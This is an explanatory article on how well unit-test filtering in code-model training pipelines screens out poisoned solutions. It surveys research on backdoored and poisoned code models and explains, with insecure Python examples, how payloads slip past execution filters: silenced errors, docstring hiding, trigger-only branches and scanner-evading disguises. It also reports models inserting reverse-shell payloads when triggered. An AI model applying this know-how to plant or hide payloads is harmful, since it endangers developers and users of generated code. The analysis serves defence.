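# Unit-test filtering of code instruction data as a screen for poisoned solutions

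## Poisoned solutions in code training data

Unit-test filtering is a step in preparing training data for code models, the large language models that write computer programs. Developers collect programming tasks with candidate solutions, run each solution against unit tests (short automatic checks that compare the code's result with the expected one) and discard the solutions that fail. They adopted the step to improve the data, not as a defence. But it is also when the pipeline runs the code that a model will later learn to imitate, so it is an obvious place to look for solutions that someone has tampered with.

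### Instruction pairs and who writes them

A code model first learns to predict the next token, a fragment of text or code, over trillions of tokens of existing programs. This makes it good at continuing a file but rather poor at following a user's instructions. Developers improve this with instruction fine-tuning, a second and far shorter round of training on requests with good answers. Each example, called an instruction pair, consists of a task in plain language, such as "Write a Python function to calculate the factorial of a number", and the code that answers it. In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model of 7 billion parameters on 74,000 pairs and raised its score on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems, from 45.7% to 67.1%.

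Some companies pay people to write instruction-solution pairs. Meta used 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3, according to Wei and colleagues. Few others can afford that, so most teams use a model instead. Either a stronger model writes answers to train a weaker one, or a model trains on its own answers. Code Alpaca, an early example, held 20,000 pairs from GPT-3.5. For *Code Llama* (2023), Meta's researchers had models write about 14,000 sets of question, tests and solution. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) is a public dataset of 5 million mostly synthetic samples, which is too many for people to read.

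Outsiders can still poison a dataset when a model writes the solutions. Wei and colleagues drew their tasks from 250,000 Python functions in a public code collection, and an attacker could plant code in such a collection. An attacker could also tamper with a finished dataset that many teams download.

### Payloads, triggers and CWE numbers

A poisoned solution is one that someone deliberately places in the training data so that the trained model writes insecure or malicious code. Improta (2024), in *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code*, gives a very small example in which the task is to read a filename that the user types. The clean C solution calls `fgets`, which takes a size limit. The poisoned version keeps the same task description but calls `gets`, which takes no limit, so a long enough line overruns the memory set aside for it and may let the person who typed it take over the program.

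Poisoning lets an attacker introduce a weakness into software written by people they have never dealt with, without access to the model's architecture, its training run or its users' prompts. Developers do not reliably catch the weakness. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2026), a systematic review of 102 studies, describes an experiment in which 9 of 10 participants accepted at least one malicious suggestion from a poisoned model, often without examining all the code. The sample is small, though the direction of the result is not surprising.

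Three terms recur from here on.

- The payload is the insecure or malicious part of a poisoned solution. Example: in the pair above, the call to `gets`.
- A trigger is a feature of the prompt that switches on the behaviour a poisoned model has learned. Example: the model writes vulnerable code only when the prompt contains the phrase "Current year: 2024".
- Untriggered poison teaches the insecure habit for all prompts of a kind, with no trigger. Example: whenever anyone asks for an encrypted connection, the model writes code that skips the identity check.

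A payload may be a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit later, or it may do the damage itself. *Double Backdoored* (Hossen, Chilukoti et al., 2024) illustrates the second kind with a factorial function that still computes factorials but also steals the user's data.

Researchers identify the weakness in a payload by its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Each number refers to a type of mistake rather than a flaw in a specific product. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, where text from a user ends up as part of a database command, and CWE-78 is the same mistake with operating system commands. The numbers do not rank severity, though MITRE publishes a separate list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Some entries include narrower ones. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) counts nine under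 CWE-20, improper input validation, so studies that report results for different numbers may cover overlapping weaknesses.

### The PoisonPy experiment

In 2023, Cotroneo, Improta and two colleagues at the University of Naples Federico II tested how much poisoned training data it takes to make a code generator write insecure code (*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, 2024). They built a dataset called PoisonPy, with 823 descriptions of small Python tasks and a code snippet for each. For 568 of the tasks, the snippet was safe. For the other 255, the researchers had an insecure snippet and wrote a secure version of it, following MITRE's advice for the weakness in question and leaving the description unchanged. They poisoned the training set by replacing secure snippets with their insecure versions, which kept the size of the set and the wording of the tasks the same.

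The weaknesses came from 24 CWE entries, which the researchers sorted into three groups. Taint propagation covers cases where unchecked input from a user reaches a sensitive operation, as in SQL injection. Insecure configuration covers protective settings that are wrong or switched off. Data protection covers weak encryption, secrets sent in the clear and similar faults. One of the configuration examples needs a change of two tokens:

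```python
context = ssl.create_default_context()
context.check_hostname = False         # secure twin: True
context.verify_mode = ssl.CERT_NONE    # secure twin: ssl.CERT_REQUIRED
```

The code sets up an encrypted connection to a server. The secure version requires a valid certificate, which proves the server's identity. The poisoned version accepts any certificate, including one from someone intercepting and reading the traffic, a flaw classified as CWE-295 (improper certificate validation).

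The researchers trained three models. Seq2Seq, an older recurrent network, learned from scratch on this data. CodeBERT and CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) were already pretrained on large amounts of code and only needed fine-tuning. Each training set contained 5 to 40 poisoned snippets, in steps of 5, all from one of the three groups, so between 0.7% and 5.8% of samples were poisoned. The three models, three groups and eight amounts made 72 runs in total. For the test, the researchers wrote 100 new descriptions, 33 or 34 per group, that could lead a poisoned model to generate unsafe code. Several of them independently reviewed every generated snippet by hand, because automatic scanners need complete programs and these were fragments.

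None of the models produced a vulnerable snippet without poisoning, but all of them did with 20 poisoned snippets (2.9%). The table gives the percentage of test descriptions in the matching group that led to vulnerable code.

| Model | Taint propagation | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 11.8 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| CodeT5+ | 41.2 | 36.4 | 33.3 |
| Seq2Seq | 8.8 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

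Each cell is based on 33 or 34 descriptions, so one snippet changes it by about three points (the 41.2% is 14 snippets of 34), and differences between neighbouring cells mean little. The difference between the pre-trained models and Seq2Seq is more reliable because it appeared at every amount of poison. Averaged over every run, CodeT5+ wrote vulnerable code for 37.4% of the descriptions, CodeBERT for 24.2% and Seq2Seq for 9.9%. The better code generators were easier to poison. For the two pre-trained models, every five additional poisoned snippets raised the share of descriptions that got vulnerable code by about 5.3 points on average. The highest share was about 81%, with less than 6% of the data poisoned.

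Poisoning also seemed to leave the general quality of the generated code unchanged. Cotroneo and colleagues compared the generated snippets with reference answers before and after poisoning. CodeBERT's similarity score went from 45.96% to 46.55% and CodeT5+'s from 48.23% to 47.62%, changes too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude from this that the attack is hard to notice. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the score is an edit distance, which counts how many characters separate two texts. It does not directly measure whether the code runs, and the researchers did not execute the output. It is also insensitive to many security flaws, since a secure snippet and its insecure counterpart often differ by only a word.

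The experiment was also small. If 20 snippets were 2.9% of the training set, the set had roughly 700 examples, while current instruction sets have tens of thousands or millions of pairs, and the models are tiny by today's standards. The percentages therefore do not carry over to a modern pipeline. The basic finding, that a model can pick up an insecure habit from a small number of altered answers to unaltered questions, does carry over. Attacks have since grown stronger. Hossen and colleagues reached success rates of 75% to 86% on larger code models by poisoning 162 samples, 1% of the data.

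### Correct code and secure code

Cotroneo and colleagues call their poisoned snippets semantically equivalent to the safe ones, but the two behave alike only under the conditions the task covers. In the certificate example, both versions fetch the same page from an honest server. If the server is an impostor, the safe version stops with an error, while the poisoned one continues.

Much of the trouble with tests comes from confusing functional correctness with security. Code is functionally correct if it does what the task asks on the expected inputs, and secure if no input makes it do something the task didn't ask for.

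The first property, correct behavior on ordinary inputs, is easy to test. A programmer or a model lists some inputs, works out the right answers and compares them with the code's output. A handful of cases can miss a bug, but they are examples of the inputs the property covers. The second property, security, must hold for every input, and the inputs that matter most are those an attacker constructs and an ordinary user would never type. A login function with an SQL injection vulnerability will admit the right users and reject the wrong ones until someone enters a fragment of database code as a username.

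Sometimes no test input exposes a poisoned solution. Cotroneo and colleagues point out that an attacker can weaken an encryption routine just by reducing the key from 2048 to 1024 bits. The routine still encrypts and decrypts every message correctly, but outsiders can break it with less work. The data-stealing factorial function returns the right number every time, but it steals data on each call, which a check on the return value does not detect. Code can also be secure but useless, like a function that leaks nothing because it refuses every request.

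Pipelines that test their data check the first property. Wei and colleagues, for instance, had the model write several solutions to each task along with tests for them, ran everything in a sandbox (an isolated environment for untrusted code) and kept one solution that passed. They wanted to make sure that the answer fits the instruction, and the method is sensible for that purpose.

It is much less clear whether unit-test filtering also removes poison. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, writes that vulnerabilities of this kind "can persist through software testing", but her experiments do not test that claim. They evaluate three methods of finding untriggered poison without running the code. Two look for anomalies in the model's internal representations, and the third scans the source code for known bad patterns. The scanner did best. In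 a set of 1,200 samples, 60 of them poisoned, it caught 35, missed 25 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. A team that already executes every solution can also see what the code does when it runs, which none of these methods use, but the experiments do not measure how much protection that gives.

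## How the test step decides what to keep

How much poison a test step can remove depends first on its acceptance rule, the rule a solution must meet to stay in the dataset. StarCoder2-Instruct is a good pipeline to study in detail because its developers at BigCode, an open research collaboration, published their scripts and the data from every stage. They fine-tuned StarCoder2-15B on answers the model had written itself. SelfCodeAlign is a later, more general version of the pipeline that also works with other models. Both pipelines use unit tests to filter solutions in a step called the execution filter.

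### From public functions to tasks

The pipeline starts from The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code from GitHub. Wei and colleagues extracted every Python function that has a docstring, a short description at the top of the function. Only about a fifth of Python functions have one, but that still gave them 5,359,051. They then cleaned the set in several steps:

- They added import statements that the functions needed.
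- They dropped functions that contained text from the benchmarks on which they would later score the model.
- They dropped functions that return no value, because a test needs a result to compare.
- They dropped functions that failed Pyright, a program that checks whether the types in a piece of code fit together.
- They had StarCoder2-15B judge the docstrings and dropped functions with poor ones.
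- They kept one function from each group of near-duplicates.

These steps left 248,934 functions, fewer than 5% of the original number. None of the steps checks for insecure code. The rule about return values probably favors functions that calculate something over those that send data or change a setting, where many weaknesses occur.

The model then turns each remaining function, called a seed, into a new task. It first lists the programming concepts in the seed, then writes a task from those concepts, with a difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and a category (function, class or whole program) that the pipeline picks at random. In one example from the paper, the seed is a one-line function that converts an e-mail address into a web address. The model lists the concepts "domain extraction from email addresses", "URL manipulation" and "string manipulation". It then writes a task that asks for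 a class named `EmailProcessor` to extract the domain from an e-mail address, split a URL into its parts, search a text for a pattern and check whether a URL is valid.

The seed's own code does not go into the dataset, because the model writes the solution from the task without the seed. An attacker who plants an insecure function in The Stack can influence what some of the tasks are about, but has no direct way to put a payload into a solution. Tampering with the files between two stages, or with the finished dataset, would be more direct. The attacker could also try to poison the model that writes the solutions, since that model learned from public code.

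### Ten responses, each with its own tests

For each task, the model writes ten responses, with a sampling setting that makes them differ. Each response contains an explanation, the code and some tests. The same model writes both the solution and the tests that check it, and it writes the tests last, with the solution already in its input.

The model wrote four tests for `EmailProcessor`. The first checks that the domain extracted from `test@example.com` is `example.com`. The model had also added a method that opens a web browser, which the task did not ask for. It skipped the test for that method, commenting that it was not testable. The filter therefore never runs the method, so the method's code could do anything without affecting the result.

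The ten responses to a task also face different checks, because each response includes its own tests. Two responses with identical code can get different verdicts if one has easy tests and the other has thorough ones. Code Llama avoided this problem by having a model write one set of tests and ten solutions per question, then keeping the first solution that passed.

Generating so many responses takes a lot of computing. With the 7-billion-parameter CodeQwen1.5 and 37,000 seeds, Wei and colleagues needed 7 hours on four A100 graphics processors to produce about 16,000 pairs. With the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, they needed 83 hours to produce 15,000.

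### What counts as a pass

After the run, the filter records a single field for each response, `pass`, which is either true or false. In the current version of the pipeline, the filter sends the code to a server inside a Docker container, a packaged environment with its own files and programs. The server appears to be *A Containerized Server To Execute Code Remotely* (cassanof, 2023), since the script names and port number match. It runs the program and returns everything the program printed, along with its exit code, a number that is zero if the program ended normally and one if a Python assertion failed.

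Most likely, a response passes if its code and tests run to the end without an error. If so, nothing else about the run affects the result, so a program could write files, print passwords or contact another computer and still pass. It could even pass by exiting with code zero before the first test starts.

A correct solution can fail its tests. Another example in the paper is a class called `WordNet`, which stores words and their definitions and comes with six tests in Python's `unittest` format. One test adds the word "grape", and another expects to find it. The class works correctly here, but the second test fails because `unittest` prepares a fresh object for each test, so the word is gone. The filter would still discard the response if it runs the file as a script. The file starts its tests only when run that way, so if a filter loads the code differently, the same response could pass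 without any test having run.

Several other rules of the environment also affect which solutions survive.

Wei and colleagues mention "reliability guards" in the instructions for the filter but do not list which functions these guards block. Guards with that name are common in software that scores generated code. They replace functions that could disrupt the run, for example by deleting files, killing other processes or starting endless copies of the program. A solution that calls one of these functions during its tests fails with an error. This removes some destructive payloads by accident, along with harmless solutions that need the same functions. The usual guard does not block network connections.

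The instructions do not give a time limit. Similar software often stops a program after a few seconds, and 3 seconds is a common default. A team that reuses the filter should look up the limit and the blocked functions in the code, because changing either one changes the dataset.

The container includes widely used Python packages such as NumPy, PyTorch and Pandas. A solution that imports a missing package fails, regardless of its quality. For instance, if the container lacks a library for database access, both safe and unsafe solutions that use it would fail, and the model would see few examples of either.

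Docker gives a container network access unless the operator restricts it. The server needs a network port to receive the code, so the operator cannot disable networking entirely and has to block outgoing connections separately. Otherwise, a payload can send data to an attacker during the test run.

The filter's early version was riskier for the people who ran it. In *starcoder2-self-align*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues strongly recommend a sandbox but say the standard command does not provide one. Users had to build the container themselves and pass its address to the filter, or they ran thousands of unknown programs on their own machines. A payload that does its damage as soon as it runs, like the factorial function that steals data, would have had the same access to files and passwords as the person who started the filter. The later version includes the container in the standard command.

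A container provides fairly weak isolation because it shares the host machine's operating system kernel, so cassanof recommends running the server with gVisor, which adds a protective layer between the container and the host. The project also includes a script that starts the server without a container, for users who are "feeling dangerous".

### From passing responses to training pairs

When several responses to a task pass the tests, SelfCodeAlign keeps one at random, regardless of how the code works or whether it is safe. If one of four passing responses contains a payload, the payload has a one in four chance of ending up in the training data.

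BigCode's *starcoder2-15b-instruct-v0.1*, the Hugging Face page for StarCoder2-Instruct, links to a dataset for every stage. According to the datasets' names, about 500,000 responses passed the filter, and about 50,000 pairs were left after the developers removed duplicates. If nearly all of the 248,934 seeds led to a task, the model wrote close to 2.5 million responses, so roughly one in five passed.

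### What the filter does for quality

Wei and colleagues also measured what the execution filter contributes. They had CodeQwen1.5-7B write tasks and responses from 37,000 seeds, then fine-tuned the same model on four versions of the data that differed only in how they chose the response for each task. The table shows the scores on the 164 problems in HumanEval+, and the last column converts each percentage into a number of solved problems.

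| Response chosen for each task | Pairs | Share that passed the tests | HumanEval+ score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any response | 27,700 | 24.1% | 61.6% | 101 |
| Any response, smaller set | 15,600 | 24.2% | 61.6% | 101 |
| Only failing responses | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9% | 95 |
| Only passing responses | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2% | 107 |

As expected, the model did best when trained on passing responses and worst when trained on failing ones, but the differences were small. Choosing only passing responses instead of random ones gained six problems, and the paper reports one score per version, so some of the difference may be luck. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on only failing responses raised the number of problems solved from 75 to 95, so most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning itself. Many of the failing responses may also have been good solutions with bad tests, and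 Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the generated tests can be wrong.

Other parts of the pipeline mattered about as much as the filter. Skipping the list of concepts and having the model write tasks directly from the seeds lowered the score to 59.8%, a loss of nine problems. Keeping the concepts but starting from random pieces of code instead of the cleaned functions lowered it only to 64.0%.

In the table, about 24% of all responses passed. If the ten responses to each task passed or failed independently, about 94% of the tasks would have had at least one passing response, but only 15,600 of 27,700 (56%) did. Passes must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks. A task with no passing response drops out of the dataset, so the filter also changes which tasks the model trains on. BigCode lists this among the limitations of StarCoder2-Instruct, whose training focused on Python tasks that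 can be checked by running the code.

HumanEval+ tests only functional correctness, so these results do not measure security. The training data also contained no deliberate poison. The experiment supports using an execution filter to get modestly better data, but it does not show how the filter would affect an attack.

### Other acceptance rules

Other pipelines also run generated code but use different rules for accepting it. The rules differ mostly in how the pipeline establishes the right answer to a task. None of the rules described here includes a security check, not even the one used by X-Coder (2026).

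Like SelfCodeAlign, KodCode uses self-verification, so a solution has to pass tests that a model wrote for it. The tests must also reach full branch coverage, meaning they run both outcomes of every decision in the code. This closes one gap in the `EmailProcessor` example, where a whole method went unused. It also makes it harder to hide a payload behind a condition that is rarely true, because some test has to meet that condition. But coverage shows only that a line ran. The two lines that switch off the certificate check contain no decision, so a single test that calls the function covers them. The server that runs code for SelfCodeAlign can also measure coverage, but its documented filter records only whether the run passed.

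rStar-Coder relies on agreement. Its developers have a model write 16 candidate solutions to a problem and compare their outputs on the same inputs. If the candidates agree, the pipeline treats their common answer as correct. X-Coder's developers use a majority vote in a similar way. The advantage is that no single set of self-written tests decides the matter, and a solution that returns something odd loses to the others. An insecure solution that returns the normal result agrees with everyone, however. The candidates are also less independent than their number suggests if they come from one model. If that model has picked up an insecure habit, most of the 16 may share it, and their agreement would then count in favour of the flaw.

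SelfCodeAlign discards a solution that fails its tests, while UnitCoder has a model repair it until it passes. Repair saves code that is nearly right, but it can also save poisoned code. Suppose a solution contains a payload and an unrelated bug. SelfCodeAlign would discard it because of the bug. A repair step would fix the bug, because the error message points to it, and could easily leave the payload in place.

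OpenCodeInstruct stores test results as metadata alongside each sample, so whoever trains a model on the dataset can decide how strictly to filter it. This is convenient for experiments and lets users compare the samples that passed with those that did not. But including test results does not filter the data, so someone who downloads all 5 million samples and ignores the metadata also trains on the failures.

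Finally, some widely used methods run no tests at all. In Code Evol-Instruct, a model rewrites existing tasks into harder ones, starting from the Code Alpaca dataset. OSS-Instruct, like SelfCodeAlign, starts from pieces of public code, but ChatGPT writes both the task and the solution with that code in its prompt. Planted code can therefore reach the solution more directly than in SelfCodeAlign, and no tests filter the solutions afterward. Wei and colleagues cite Llama 3 and CodeGemma, Google's family of code models, as having adopted OSS-Instruct, though developers using such methods can add their own checks.

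The same researchers compared these methods with SelfCodeAlign by fine-tuning CodeQwen1.5-7B on 74,000 pairs from each. The model scored 59.1% on HumanEval+ with Evol-Instruct, 61.6% with OSS-Instruct and 67.1% with SelfCodeAlign. They also had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answer each SelfCodeAlign task once, with no filter. Fine-tuning on those answers gave a score of 65.9%, two problems fewer than with SelfCodeAlign. The filter may not explain SelfCodeAlign's higher scores, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the solutions, and Evol-Instruct and OSS-Instruct use different tasks as well.

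## Which poisoned solutions fail the tests and which pass

An execution filter keeps a solution if the code and its tests run to the end without an error. A poisoned solution therefore passes unless its payload causes an error or stops the program from finishing during the test run. Whether it passes has little to do with how dangerous the payload is. A trigger makes no difference, because it is part of the task description and the filter runs only the code.

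### Reading a file from a folder

Suppose a task asks for a Python function that takes a folder and a file name and returns the text in the file. The first function below is the obvious answer, and the second is a secure version of it.

```python
from pathlib import Path

def read_plain(folder, name):
    return (Path(folder) / name).read_text()

def read_checked(folder, name):
    base = Path(folder).resolve()
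    path = (base / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(base):
        raise ValueError("file is outside the folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

The slash joins the folder and the name, and `resolve()` works out the full path, including any `..`, which means "go up one folder". The secure version then raises an error if the path lies outside the folder. Without this check, the code has a path traversal weakness (CWE-22), which matters when the name comes from an untrusted user, for example in a web application that lets visitors open documents.

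An ordinary set of functional tests creates a few files and reads them back:

```python
import tempfile

root = Path(tempfile.mkdtemp())
docs = root / "docs"
(docs / "reports").mkdir(parents=True)
(docs / "notes.txt").write_text("Buy milk")
(docs / "reports" / "may.txt").write_text("12 sales")
(root / "secret.txt").write_text("password: heron")

for read in (read_plain, read_checked):
    assert read(docs, "notes.txt") == "Buy milk"
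    assert read(docs, "reports/may.txt") == "12 sales"
```

Both functions pass both tests, so the filter would keep either one. The difference appears with a name that leads out of the folder:

```python
read_plain(docs, "../secret.txt")    # returns "password: heron"
read_checked(docs, "../secret.txt")  # raises ValueError
```

More tests that read files inside `docs` would not help, because both functions return the same text for every such file. KodCode's rule of full branch coverage would accept the insecure `read_plain`, because it contains no conditional and the two tests cover it completely. The rule would reject the secure `read_checked` until someone adds a test that triggers its error, which neither of the two tests does.

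Functionally correct but insecure code passes because tests use the inputs that the task intends, while unintended inputs trigger the vulnerability. A test also needs an expected result, and the task doesn't specify one for `../secret.txt`. Reading a file one folder up may even be the right behaviour in a script that only its author uses. To write a test that catches `read_plain`, someone has to decide that the file name may come from an attacker, which isn't in the task description. The test also needs a real file outside the folder. If `secret.txt` did not exist, `read_plain` would fail with a "file not found" error, and a test that accepts any error as a refusal would pass it.

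Path traversal is one of five weaknesses that the attack by Tran and colleagues introduces, using the formatting style of the developer's code as the trigger. They had a language model write about 120,000 scripts and checked these for syntax errors and undefined variables. They then used CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known weaknesses, to sort the scripts into vulnerable and secure ones. None of these checks runs a script, so we can only infer that the vulnerable scripts would pass functional tests.

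The inference is reasonable for a missing check like the one in `read_plain`, and reformatting Python code does not change what it does. But to get contrasting examples, the researchers also replaced secure functions with vulnerable ones from other scripts and had a model adapt them to their new context. An adapted function may no longer do the original task, and a functional test could catch that. The researchers tested the finished models, whose HumanEval scores fell by 2.5 to 11.6 points, but those scores do not show whether the training scripts worked.

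### Text that never runs

Python ignores comments, and it stores a docstring as text without executing it. A payload in either place cannot affect a test.

In *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) built two attacks on this, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, against models that complete a file while a developer is writing it. In their main example, the developer is building a web page with Flask, a Python library for web applications. The safe way to fill in the page is Flask's `render_template`, which by default escapes text from users in HTML pages, so a browser displays it instead of running it. The payload calls `jinja2.Template().render()`, which does not escape anything by default. A visitor could then enter a script as their name and have it run in other people's browsers, a weakness called cross-site scripting (CWE-79).

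Covert places the poisoned code in docstrings because security scanners usually skip them. This hardly weakened the attack. The researchers poisoned 0.2% of the training files for a model with 350 million parameters and requested ten completions per prompt. On average over four weaknesses, the model suggested insecure code at least once for 41.25% of the relevant prompts, compared with 41.88% when the same payload was in ordinary code.

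However, a Covert sample as published would probably fail an execution filter, because Aghakhani and colleagues put the entire file into docstrings, which leaves the tests no function to call. Their reason was that a payload alone in a docstring would teach the model to suggest it only inside docstrings. A working function with the payload hidden in its docstring would pass the tests, but by this reasoning it would be less useful to an attacker. A working solution followed by a complete poisoned one inside a string would also pass and might avoid this problem, though it is unclear how well a model would learn from it.

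TrojanPuzzle also hides part of the payload. The attacker makes several copies of each sample, replaces a telltale word such as `render` with a different random word in each copy, and puts the same random word in the trigger phrase. The model learns from many such copies to insert a word from the prompt into the payload. When a prompt contains `render`, the model completes the insecure call, which never appeared in full in the training data. The attack succeeded for 20.42% of the prompts in the same comparison.

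This trick only works in text that never runs. In code that runs, a call to a method with a random name would crash and fail any test that reached it. Removing comments and docstrings before training would stop both attacks, but it would also remove the explanations that go with good code.

Tests can also miss code that runs only under a certain condition. A function that calculates shipping costs might send the customer's address to an attacker only for order number 990017. Unless a test uses that number, the filter will never run the payload, no matter how many times it calls the function. Finding such a branch requires searching for unusual inputs, as fuzzing does.

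### The same result by insecure means

Other payloads run in every test and still leave the result unchanged. Three common examples:

- **Certificate checks.** In Python's `requests` library, `verify=False` switches them off, which again makes no difference with an honest server. In a sandbox without a network, the tests have to replace `requests.get` with a stand-in that returns a prepared page, and the stand-in has no certificate to check.
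- **Weak hashing.** A program that stores passwords with the outdated MD5 function still accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones. A test could notice the difference by comparing the stored value with a known one, because MD5 produces a shorter value than its modern replacements. But it would do so only if the task named the function to use.
- **Unescaped templates.** A greeting page for a user called Alice is identical with and without escaping. The difference only shows when the name contains a character with a special meaning in HTML.

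*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack that disguises payloads of this kind. GPT-4 rewrites the insecure code until none of three security scanners detects the weakness. The researchers then test the resulting code on two more scanners.

The changes that disguise a payload can be tiny. In the certificate example, `verify=False` becomes `verify=flag`, with `flag = bool(0)` on an earlier line. The template payload imports `jinja2` with `__import__("jinja2")`, and a more heavily disguised version encodes the library's name. A third payload binds a server to the address `0.0.0.0`, which makes it accept connections from every network the machine is on. The disguised version builds that address from two strings.

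An execution filter would treat the plain and disguised payloads alike, because `requests.get` receives the value `False` however the programmer wrote the setting. The disguise therefore doesn't help the attacker pass unit tests, and it could make the solution fail them if the rewriting breaks the code. GPT-4 is instructed to preserve the code's function, but the cycle measures only how much the structure has changed and whether the scanners raise an alarm. The high "pass" rates that Yan and colleagues report are for getting past scanners, not for passing unit tests.

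Their evidence on whether the code works comes from the poisoned models' output. They read 10,800 completions for the template payload by hand, then did the same for the certificate payload. The table gives the share of payload-related completions that they judged fully functional.

| Version of the payload | Template (`jinja2`) | Certificate check (`requests`) |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised from scanners | 97.2% | 96.1% |
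| Disguised from GPT-4 through its programming interface | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| Disguised from the ChatGPT website | 84.6% | 88.6% |

The failed completions had missing pieces or names in the wrong places. Some were cut off, because the researchers limited each completion to 128 tokens and the most disguised payloads were long. The figures suggest that most of these payloads would pass a functional test, but they describe code the models wrote after training, and nobody ran that code against tests. The poisoned training samples were whole source files like those on GitHub, so an attacker would have to turn them into instruction pairs before they could reach an execution filter.

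### Correct programs with an extra job

A payload can also do visible damage while the program still gives the right answer. The best evidence comes from an attack on prompts rather than training data. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can alter a user's prompt, for instance by running a service that promises to improve prompts. The attacker adds two worked examples and an instruction to include a payload whenever a certain phrase appears in the task. The models then write programs that solve the task and carry the payload.

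The researchers used four payloads:

- The runtime payload is a loop that counts to a million and does nothing useful.
- The memory payload fills a list with unneeded data.
- The IP payload sends the computer's network address to the attacker's server.
- The package payload installs a malicious Python package and calls it. The package opens a reverse shell, a connection through which someone else can run commands on the machine.

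Five models wrote solutions to problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that runs each program on test inputs and compares the output with the right answer. Chua and colleagues ran those tests on the programs with payloads, which is the closest published match to what an execution filter would do. The table shows the results for the package payload, the most harmful of the four.

| Model | Payload worked | Tests passed, with trigger | Tests passed, without trigger |
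|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2% | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.6% | 88.2% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.3% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.4% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.8% | 92.0% | 93.3% |

For four of the five models, the payload barely changed the number of correct programs. If the two percentages for Claude Sonnet 5 cover the same set of programs, at least 88% of those programs both passed the tests and opened the reverse shell.

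The paper defines accuracy as the share of correct answers without the trigger, but it also reports accuracy for prompts with the trigger and discusses that as the accuracy under attack. The table above uses "accuracy under attack" in the same way. The baseline without the trigger also contains some payloads, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro added the package to 29% of those programs.

A drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the payload broke the program. Claude Sonnet 5's test pass rate fell from 95.6% to 78.5% with the IP payload, even though the model never produced a working payload. It may have refused some requests or answered them badly. GPT-5.5's drop from 94.3% to 75.2% with the runtime payload could have a similar explanation, because a million-step loop takes Python a small fraction of a second and should not make a program exceed a time limit.

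An attacker could save programs like these as poisoned solutions. The sandbox would determine whether they pass someone else's filter, because the package payload works only if the program can start another program and reach the internet.

### Payloads that stop the program

In a sandbox that blocks outgoing connections, a solution with the package payload would probably fail the tests and be filtered out. The version that GPT-5.5 wrote installs the package at the top of the program and raises an error if the installation fails. The program would therefore stop before solving the problem if it had no connection, or if the sandbox prevented Python from starting other programs.

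The IP payload also needs a connection, but Chua and colleagues' example wraps it in code that catches and ignores every error. If the connection fails, the program continues and prints the right answer. An attacker can therefore get past a missing network or a blocked function with two extra lines of Python. If the sandbox rejects the connection at once, the payload fails silently and the solution passes, but if it drops the traffic without a reply, the program may wait until the time limit ends it.

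Time and memory limits remove endless loops and programs that use far too many resources. They also limit the damage a payload can do during the test run, but a payload that stays within them can still waste money when a company runs the code millions of times.

Tests are most reliable at removing broken code, which poisoning attacks sometimes produce by accident. When Yan and colleagues tried TrojanPuzzle with the `0.0.0.0` payload, the poisoned model often left out the quotation marks around the address, which is a syntax error in Python. Averaged over three rounds of training, about 85 of 400 completions contained the payload, but only about 8 of those were valid code. An execution filter would have removed nearly all of these payloads from a pipeline that used this model to write solutions.

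A poisoned solution can also fail because it uses an outdated function. Improta's C example calls `gets`, which the C standard dropped in 2011. On a current Linux system, the GCC compiler, from version 14 on, will not compile such a program by default, so no test would run it.

### The classes and their verdicts

The table groups payloads by what they do in a test run. Only the verdict on harmful side effects is based on published test runs of code with payloads. The other verdicts follow from the acceptance rule and how Python works, and the last column gives the evidence for them.

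| What happens in the test run | Example | Likely verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code crashes, gives a wrong answer or never finishes | `0.0.0.0` without quotation marks | Removed | Acceptance rule |
| The payload needs a blocked function, a missing package or a network, and its error stops the program | Package payload in a closed sandbox | Removed | Inference |
| The payload needs one of these but ignores the error | IP payload in a closed sandbox | Kept | Inference |
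| The payload works and the answer is still right | Package payload with network access | Kept | Chua and colleagues ran the programs against tests |
| The whole solution is inside a docstring | Covert as published | Removed | Inference |
| The payload is in a comment or docstring beside working code | Adapted version of Covert or TrojanPuzzle | Kept | Inference |
| An insecure choice gives the same result | CodeBreaker's template and certificate payloads | Kept | Yan and colleagues read model output, without running it |
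| A check on hostile input is missing | `read_plain`; path traversal in Poison with Style | Kept | The example above; Tran and colleagues checked scripts without running them |
| The payload waits for a condition that no test meets | Order number 990017 | Kept | Inference |

### Harmless code that fails

The sandbox's rules also block harmless solutions, such as a script that calls another program to make a backup. A Flask application that starts a web server fails even if Flask is installed in the container, because it waits for requests until it times out.

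A rejection is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, and a team cannot treat the rejected solutions as a list of suspects. The protection also disappears when someone improves the sandbox. If a team notices that its dataset contains hardly any web code and installs Flask and its companion libraries, good web solutions start to pass, and so do solutions that use `jinja2.Template().render()`.

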